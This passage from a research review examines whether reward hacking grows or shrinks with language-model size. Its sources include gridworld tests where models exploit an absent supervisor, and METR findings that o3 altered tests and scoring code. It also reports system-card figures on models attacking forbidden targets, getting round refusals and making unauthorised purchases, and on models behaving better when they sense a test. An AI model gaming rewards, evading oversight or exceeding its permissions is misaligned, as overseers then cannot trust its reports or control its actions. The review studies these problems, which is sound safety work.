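| Stepping on and off one tile | 25 | 0 |
| Trained 7B model | About 22 | About 0 |
| Trained 14B model | About 22 | About 0 |

Both models came close to the highest possible observed reward without making progress around the track. The two smaller models learned the same exploit. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that agents trained from scratch on the observed reward also find it, so the exploit doesn't require a language model.

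In Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route crosses a tile that carries a 30-point penalty. A supervisor is present in half of the games, and the observed reward includes the penalty only in those games. The hidden reward always includes it, because the agent should take the longer route whether or not the supervisor is present.

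After training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10 in two of its three runs, while the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. With these rounded figures, the gap between the two rewards is 15 points for both models, although Çağatan and Zhao write that it narrows at the larger size.

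This is because each unsupervised crossing adds 30 points to the gap, and half of the games are unsupervised. A policy that crosses the tile once in every unsupervised game therefore has an average gap of 15, whatever it does in the supervised ones. The gap shows that both models nearly always took the shortcut when unsupervised, but it can't show how they behaved under supervision.

The observed rewards suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model learned to behave well when supervised and take the shortcut otherwise, which is the behavior Leike and colleagues designed the game to detect. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) puts the shortcut's observed reward at 47 without a supervisor and 17 with one, after the penalty, so a policy that always takes the shortcut averages at most 32. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 25, which is compatible with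 taking the shortcut every time. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 40, so it must have taken the longer route in many supervised games.

The larger model still scores higher on hidden reward because it avoids the tile more often. Its advantage comes from responding to the supervisor, and there is no sign that it became less willing to exploit the supervisor's absence. The figures are approximate, and Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs in both games before they had fully converged.

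### Did the models explore too little?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploits to the models' initial competence. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on a strategy that works before trying the safe alternative. GRPO then reinforces that strategy because it scores better than the more varied attempts in the same group.

They tried several ways to make the models explore more or learn more precisely:

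- A variant of GRPO that compares individual moves made from the same position led to the same behaviour in Absent Supervisor.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

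The models could choose valid moves before training, but their scores at that point are hard to reconcile with the idea that they already knew how to pursue the reward. In Absent Supervisor, the four sizes had average observed rewards between −47 and −63. An agent that uses all 50 moves without reaching the goal gets −50, so the models rarely reached it by any route.

A simpler explanation for the hacking in Absent Supervisor is that the shortcut earns more observed reward than the longer route whenever the supervisor is away. An agent that had explored every route would still choose the shortcut, and none of the attempted fixes removed its advantage. If the 14-billion-parameter model did take the longer, safe route under supervision, it had already found that route and used it only when it earned more reward.

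Too little exploration is a better explanation for Boat Race, where laps and the exploit earn the same reward. A policy will tend to keep whichever it learns to do reliably first, and stepping on and off one tile is easier than steering around a track. But finding the honest solution might still not be enough, since GRPO doesn't reinforce a perfect lap more than a perfect exploit.

In Island Navigation, another of the games, the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, and the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller ones learned to walk into the water, which ends the game after a few moves and so loses fewer points than wandering until time runs out. This isn't reward hacking, because the observed reward correctly scores the water as a bad result. At 14 billion parameters, one run learned to reach the goal and earned about 45 points.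 This suggests that a larger model can escape a poor strategy if the reward favours the better one, though the other runs did not repeat the success.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without training them on the games. In Boat Race, the reasoning version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48.4. The instruction-tuned version of the same size earned −9.1, or 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini found the exploit and earned 12.7. In Absent Supervisor, both Qwen3 models and both OpenAI models had gaps of 13.5 to 17.1 points between observed and hidden reward. So some large models can complete laps instead of exploiting the reward, but parameter count alone doesn't determine which ones do.

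### Why the smallest models rely on templates

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found less exploitation in larger models over a much wider range of sizes. The researchers trained Llama models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion) on questions whose honest answers reveal something awkward. In one, an activist asks how a protest is going, and the model knows that the activist's personal data has leaked.

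The training used a simulated labeller that usually preferred a lie to the truth. A lie detector, which used the model's internal activations, sent the answers it flagged to a more reliable labeller. The resulting preferences trained a reward model, which supplied the proxy reward. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of outputs that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

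Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty so that every policy moved about the same distance from its starting point. This removes one common problem in comparing model sizes, but each reward model was as large as its policy, so the comparison varies both sizes at once. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models more strongly preferred undetected lies to honest answers. The larger policies were still more honest, which Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute to those policies being more honest before reinforcement learning. The KL penalty then kept them close to that starting point. Their lower rate of deception therefore doesn't show that larger models would remain more honest if training let them move further.

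They also asked GPT-4o to look for signs of reward hacking in the trained models' writing, such as repeated tokens and stock openings, and to score each set of outputs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more severe signs. The smallest Llama model scored 0.25, and scores fell clearly as the Llama models got larger. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.30. The Qwen scores also fell overall, but they rose slightly at 4 and 32 billion parameters and were lowest at 14 billion.

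Nearly all of the smallest Qwen model's answers began with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". This template suits honest answers to awkward questions, so it could raise the reward even if the model paid little attention to the details. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model relied more on length than their larger ones did. But many of the templated answers were truthful, so they didn't necessarily fail the task. These scores measure how formulaic the writing is, so they can't be compared with the hack rates in other experiments.

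### What separates the cases

A larger model has less need for an exploit if it can do the task honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of task difficulty without changing the models. They gave five large language models three puzzles, along with a file system that contained a hidden solution and a bug the models could exploit. They made the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose with each step in difficulty.

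This experiment involved no training, so it shows only that models use available exploits more often when honest success is harder. Still, it supports the idea that a larger model could hack less on a given task simply because the task is easier for it.

Greater ability at the task does not reduce hacking if an exploit is equally easy for models of every size and earns the same reward as honest work. The medical-answer experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is an example. Early in training, the reference judges rejected about 39% of the criteria newly credited by the weak verifier, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

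Size made so little difference because any of the three policies could write the kinds of answers that the verifier wrongly credited. Across the paper's main runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the verifier's most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was to credit an answer that met only one part of a requirement with several parts. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. A policy could write such answers without knowing anything about the verifier, and an incomplete answer earned as much credit as a complete one.

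The programming exploits that Beigi and colleagues studied were different, because using them reliably took some understanding of how the tests worked. On these tasks, greater ability could make a model better at both honest programming and cheating. Whether larger models cheated more or less would then depend on which skill improved faster. A direct test of this explanation would need to vary the difficulty of the honest task and the difficulty of the exploit separately at several model sizes, and none of these experiments does that.

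## Does a stronger verifier offset a stronger model?

A stronger verifier reduces hacking when the policy is earning reward from the verifier's mistakes. It doesn't solve the problem when the verifier correctly applies a rule that leaves out something the designers care about. In an experiment with medical questions, a stronger verifier kept exploitation of grading errors from growing. But on 78% of questions, judges who graded without the list of criteria preferred the model's answers from before training.

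The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that exploitation depends on the policy's size relative to its verifier's, partly because a verifier's parameter count is a poor guide to its reliability.

### Larger reward models are harder to over-optimise

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the policy the same size, and trained each reward model on 90,000 comparisons. In their formula for reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed the same at every reward-model size, while $\beta$, the coefficient that lowers the gold reward, fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Each tenfold increase in reward-model size reduced $\beta$ by about the same amount.

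Equal reductions in $\beta$ have larger and larger effects on the peak. With an invented $\alpha$ of 1, the formula gives:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

In this setting, the reward model's own size mattered much more than the ratio of policy size to reward-model size. Shrinking the reward model made the peak come earlier, but making the policy five times as large barely moved it. If only the ratio mattered, that larger policy would have moved the peak as much as a reward model one-fifth the size.

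A larger reward model can't make up for having very little data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Reusing the data didn't help either. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

### How much data a harder-optimised policy needs

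*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on how much any policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. Leaving out small constants, the limit is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is again the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The spread of gold rewards among possible answers is $\sigma$, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

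The formula comes from a selection problem. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $n$ random answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ better than average. A divergence budget of $K$ lets the policy pick the best of roughly $e^K$ answers, but $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ of them. If the policy moves past that point, the comparisons no longer indicate which answers are better.

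The paper therefore recommends a budget of about $\log(pM)$. If $p$ is 1, for simplicity, the budgets and limits are:

| Comparisons | Divergence budget | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7σ |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 4.8σ |
| 100 million | 18.4 | 6.1σ |

Doubling the divergence budget from 9.2 to 18.4 raises the number of comparisons a developer needs from 10,000 to 100 million, but raises the largest possible gain by only 41%. Each extra unit of divergence takes at least 2.7 times as much data. With the paper's method of comparing every pair in a small set of answers, it takes about 7.4 times as much.

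These budgets are not a stopping rule for GRPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to get the same improvement. The formula also gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't predict how far the gold reward will fall if a policy exceeds its budget.

To test the law, the paper used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well.

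The experiment did not vary policy size. All the answers came from one 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers selected or reweighted them without training a policy. The law therefore describes how much data it takes to optimise a given policy harder, but does not show whether a larger policy needs more. Policy size could affect the formula through $\sigma$. If a large model's answers are more uniformly good, it has less to gain, as Gao and colleagues observed.

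Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ such stages would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. With coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ and a divergence of 100, the gold reward would rise by 0.79 over the whole run with one stage and by 3.56 with two. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same at each stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

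### The most accurate verifier may not be the best teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the scores vary little among the answers the policy writes, however accurately the reward model ranks them.

Different policies can therefore need different reward models. Suppose a question has two excellent answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first, while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model. The second reward model would give nearly all of the policy's answers the same score, so the policy would learn almost nothing from it. A policy that sometimes writes the second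 answer but never the first would learn quickly from the second reward model but not from the first.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to 3 billion parameters and four public reward models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward varied from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise as much. High variance speeds up learning even when the reward model is inaccurate.

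Another experiment used a version of the gold reward altered to keep its rankings but bring the scores closer together. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. The theory and these experiments are mostly about how quickly the policy improves, however, and in longer runs with the less accurate reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

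A reward model chosen for a small policy may therefore be unsuitable for a larger one. It might separate bad answers from decent ones but give similar scores to everything the larger policy writes.

In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to how well it worked as a source of reward. Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than Answer-Only judges at every size. But when the judges supplied the reward, training with Answer-Only judges led to a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge was itself an Answer-Only model. Making the Answer-Only judge larger kept improving the results of a 4-billion-parameter policy, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. Making the Thinking judge larger helped less consistently.

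### When the judge is weaker than the policy

A small judge that reasons before scoring can train a policy better than a larger judge that does not. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 120-billion-parameter gold judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy hacked a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first. The same policy earned high scores from the gold judge when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first.

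But the policy earned those scores by learning a kind of output that also misled the gold judge. The same kind of output misled GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark. Measuring the hack rate would not have revealed this, because the outputs scored well on both the proxy and the gold measure.

So a gold judge 15 times the policy's size did not prevent reward hacking. The small judge was trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and may have acquired its weaknesses along with its standards. That can't fully explain the result, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

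Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried to help a weak judge. They trained a policy of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon exceeded it.

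In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The highest accuracy on held-out problems was:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
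|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The baseline's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. Its solutions increasingly included text imitating the judge's commentary. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

Part of that stability could come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the debate policy may have been optimised less in the same number of steps. They don't report a baseline with the lower learning rate.

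Weakening the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words made hacking come faster, even though neither the judge's parameter count nor the policy changed. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss, bringing accuracy close to that of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In this experiment, the judge's ability to check the work mattered, and the policy's own arguments could partly substitute for it.

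Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Even with the limit, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake.

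### When the verifier follows an incomplete rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates a verifier's errors from flaws in the rubric, the list of criteria for each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marks as met. The paper trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS 120B.

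The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A newly credited criterion counted as an error only if all three judges rejected it, so the error rates are probably underestimates.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
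| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but both made nearly the same kinds of mistake. Parameter count alone would not have predicted which verifiers were reliable. On the medical questions, a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model agreed with the panel 90.4% of the time, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed only 61.9% of the time.

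The paper used the strong verifier only with the 7-billion-parameter policy and trained the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies only against the weak one, so it doesn't establish that a strong verifier remains effective against a stronger policy. Hacking grew by a similar amount at all three sizes under the weak verifier, which suggests that the strong one might also remain effective at larger sizes, but this is a guess.

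Even with the strong verifier, the trained policy's answers became worse in ways that the rubric did not measure. When the panel judged medical answers with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

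About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length and contained more of the listed facts, but also more false claims. Even a verifier that marked every criterion correctly could reinforce this change.

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline. Without the rubric, the panel followed a prompt that told it to count false claims and mark down long lists with several errors. A patient who wanted a thorough answer might be more forgiving, but the loss of factual accuracy would matter to almost any reader.

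A stronger verifier limited the damage. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Some of the harm therefore came from grading errors. To remove the rest, developers would have to change the rubric, for instance by giving more weight to accuracy or penalising irrelevant material. The paper suggests such changes but does not test them.

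The same distinction applies to the simpler rewards in earlier experiments. A program that awards points for correct tags on a wrong answer is scoring the tags correctly, so replacing it with a larger model would leave the incentive unchanged. Beigi and colleagues cut the hack rate sharply by switching to complete programming tests, without using a larger model as the checker.

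## Do the largest models still exploit their rewards?

The largest models still exploit their rewards, but nobody has shown whether their size makes this more or less common. Most controlled comparisons stop at 32 billion parameters. Two go further, to 200 and 405 billion, but the first doesn't measure over-optimisation, and the second enlarges the reward model along with the policy. The rest of the evidence comes from individual training runs and from tests of commercial models, and developers seldom disclose how large those commercial models are.

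### Two format rules in a very large run

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a trillion-parameter base model on mathematics without human-written solutions. They also trained a 104-billion-parameter model. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger model uses 63 billion and the smaller one 7.4 billion, so by that measure the smaller one is no bigger than many of the policies in earlier sections.

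A response could earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for its format. Tang and colleagues compared two format rules:

- Format A required tags around the reasoning and left the rest of the response free.
- Format B required tags around the reasoning and a second pair around the answer, and the response had to end straight after the last tag. A response that ran on earned nothing.

Under Format A, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, because the model gave its answer and then kept writing garbled text. Format B prevented this, and Tang and colleagues used it for all their main training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama base model had collapsed under a strict format penalty, but the 104-billion-parameter model learned mathematics under Format B's penalty.

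Tang and colleagues say that the model exploited the loose rule. This was not quite reward hacking by the definition used here, because the extra text earned no extra reward. The update rule may explain the extra text better. Early in training, Tang and colleagues summed the loss over every token without dividing by the length of the response. A response of 2,000 tokens therefore affected the policy about twice as much as one of 1,000 tokens with the same advantage, and Format A did not limit the length.

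Answers also kept getting longer on easy problems that the model already solved. A problem gives no training signal when every sampled answer earns the full reward, so the extra length probably carried over from harder problems. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response but barely raised the reward. When Tang and colleagues divided the loss by response length, responses stopped growing, which also suggests that the update rule caused the growth.

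These tests provide little evidence about trillion-parameter models. Tang and colleagues compared format rules, length limits and loss rules only on the 104-billion-parameter model, and they did not try Format A on the trillion-parameter one. The result on easy problems probably comes from the smaller model too, although the paper doesn't specify the model alongside that result.

### What changed at a trillion parameters

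The trillion-parameter model was more accurate, solving 89.1% of the 2024 AIME competition problems after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller model solved 71.7% after 5,200. The smaller model also needed an extra reward to organise its reasoning into clear steps and check its work, which the larger model did without one.

The larger model showed its own questionable behavior, sometimes abandoning its reasoning and guessing as it approached what it treated as its token limit. Asked to count the triangles in a grid with a diagonal line, it stopped counting and guessed 20.

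The reward encourages this guessing. An unfinished response earns nothing, while a correctly formatted guess earns 1 point for its format and, if it has a 5% chance of being right, another 0.05 points on average. Tang and colleagues give examples of guessing but don't report how often it happens, so it is unclear whether the smaller model guessed less often.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

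*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) held size fixed by comparing four models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. Specification gaming here means scoring well on a test through behaviour that the developers or users did not intend.

The study used eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a customer-service agent can raise its rating by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. In another, one of several task files is empty, and a loose check will accept an invented answer. The exploits were deliberately easy, so that the results would reflect a model's willingness to use them more than its skill.

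The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. The smallest rise was in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose earlier version had already learned from other models' written reasoning. The next smallest was 56%, in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek pair. But that pair and the remaining two come from different companies and were trained differently, so this isn't evidence that large models are less affected.

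Averaged over the models, the exploit rate rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Much of the reinforcement learning had used programming and mathematics problems, so the models may have learned to exploit tests there. They may also have become competent enough to try, since some of the earlier versions made too little progress in the harder settings for an exploit to be possible.

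More reasoning at test time had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six commercial models at two levels of reasoning effort. All six exploited more at the higher level, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Anthropic's two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with reasoning switched off.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a related experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research tested what the model did when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. As training progressed, the model more often did what the grader would reward.

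Rogero also covers a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers taught a model about exploits that worked in some of the company's own programming environments, then trained it in those environments with reinforcement learning. At first, the model hacked in fewer than 1% of attempts. Once it had learned to hack, it also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. The study shows that the environments used to train a commercial model can reinforce hacking, but not how often a model would find the exploits unaided, because the researchers had described them.

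### One model, very different rates

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit evaluator, reports its tests of o3. The model sometimes changed tests or scoring code, or found stored answers, instead of doing the work. It did this in 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks. The behavior was more than 43 times as common on a collection of AI research tasks, or about 30% of runs, and occurred in every run of one of those tasks.

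METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On the research tasks, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea of doing so. Those tasks were also harder, and o3 acted through different software.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the hacking. After o3 had planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Instructions did little to prevent hacking. On one task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so these differences from the original prompt, of two and three runs, could be chance.

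METR points out that its tests give the model no reward, so o3's hacking is evidence of what it learned earlier, in training that outsiders can't inspect. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than previous models, but it had not measured the rate across models.

### Larger and smaller versions of one generation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives results for several versions of the same generation. Sol was the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and Luna was the cheapest. Luna is probably smaller than Sol, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of either.

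One test uses very difficult computer-security problems, on which a model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI placed a second copy in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Other tests measure whether a model tries to get round a refused request, and whether it causes harm such as an unauthorised purchase during office work. These are less direct evidence about reward hacking, but they also show whether a model puts finishing the task ahead of its limits. The share of runs with such behaviour was:

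| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the forbidden target | 19.7% | 59.6% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a refused request | 4.3% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Caused harm in office tasks, default instructions | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Caused harm in office tasks, no rule about asking first | 19.7% | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Sol attacked the forbidden target three times as often as Luna, and 89% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 50% of Luna's. Reaching the target took considerable skill, so Luna may have attacked less because it found fewer openings. This fits the programming experiments with smaller models, in which exploits that took skill became more common as model size increased.

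The office tasks show no such pattern. Luna and Sol caused harm about equally often, and Terra, the version between them, caused it least often, at 5.7% with the default instructions and 13.5% without the rule. Making an unauthorised purchase takes no special skill, so a more capable model has little extra opportunity to do it.

### Rates that rise and fall between releases

Wang and colleagues say their theory of reward hacking explains why it gets worse as models get smarter. Reports on recent models conflict on whether it does. Rogero calls the results mixed and lists studies on both sides.

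Several studies suggest that more capable models hack their rewards more. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested on one set of software tasks. A report from the company Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, found the same pattern except among Claude models. These last two studies therefore disagree about which developers' models hack more as they become more capable.

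The evidence for a fall is just as substantial. *SpecBench*, a set of long programming tasks, found less hacking in more capable models. Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when the company published Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it in April. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that document, says the model hacked less than all its predecessors on impossible programming tasks. Its rates, beside those of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, were:

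| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The models differ most when the prompt forbids hacking. Mythos Preview followed that instruction far more often, while Opus 4.6 hacked slightly more on the computer tasks when told not to.

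Reward-hacking rates can also rise and then fall across successive models from one company. In a small test described in *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, Claude 3.7 hacked more than both the earlier Claude 3.5 and the later Claude Opus 4.

### Did GPT-6 really stop?

The sharpest fall is in OpenAI's forbidden-target test, from 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for all three GPT-6 models. Astra, one of the new models, solved only 1.3% of the problems honestly, compared with 0.3% for the old Sol, so honest solutions don't explain the fall. Greater ability doesn't explain it either, because the new Sol was about as good at computer security as the old one. Something else in the training must have changed, or the models recognised the test.

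OpenAI says it changed the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning, and that its training penalises cheating. It developed the forbidden-target test after a July 2026 incident in which its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on evaluations. It says it did not build any training environments to imitate the test. If so, the models applied a general lesson about cheating to a new situation.

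A serious alternative explanation is that Astra may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort, so it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model. But in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary programming work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested. This is evidence against recognition being the whole explanation, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

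Other tests did find the behaviour in Astra. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated security problems in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, so the institute doesn't know whether Astra would act this way against real targets.

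*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a large improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is hard to believe because OpenAI released them less than two months apart and probably trained them in similar ways. The similarity in training is a guess, since OpenAI has not described the training in detail. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who say the system card also doesn't always explain its tests properly. Their example is a test of false statements for which OpenAI didn't give the number of questions.

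### Why releases are not a scale series

A graph of hack rates against release dates doesn't show how hacking changes with model size, because a newer model could be smaller than the one it replaces. Developers rarely publish the sizes. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of both models as undisclosed.

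Developers also change more than size between releases. They may lengthen the reinforcement learning or add new environments, which could raise the hack rate, and they may repair flawed tests or start to penalise cheating, which could lower it. If a larger model hacks more or less after all four changes, its size may have raised the rate, lowered it or had no effect. Even where the size is public, it doesn't fully determine behaviour, since the two 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 behaved differently in the boat game.

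Measured hacking rates also depend on the test. Opus 4.6 hacked in 24% of impossible computer tasks and 45% of impossible programming tasks in Anthropic's tests, and METR found that it attempted to hack in about 80% of runs on an early version of another benchmark. These differences are larger than the gaps between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview when the prompt didn't forbid hacking, which were 7.5 points on programming tasks and 10.7 on computer tasks. Comparing releases is therefore useful only if every model takes the same test, and even then an easy test may hide a difference. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that didn't hack the standard tasks began to do so on harder versions.
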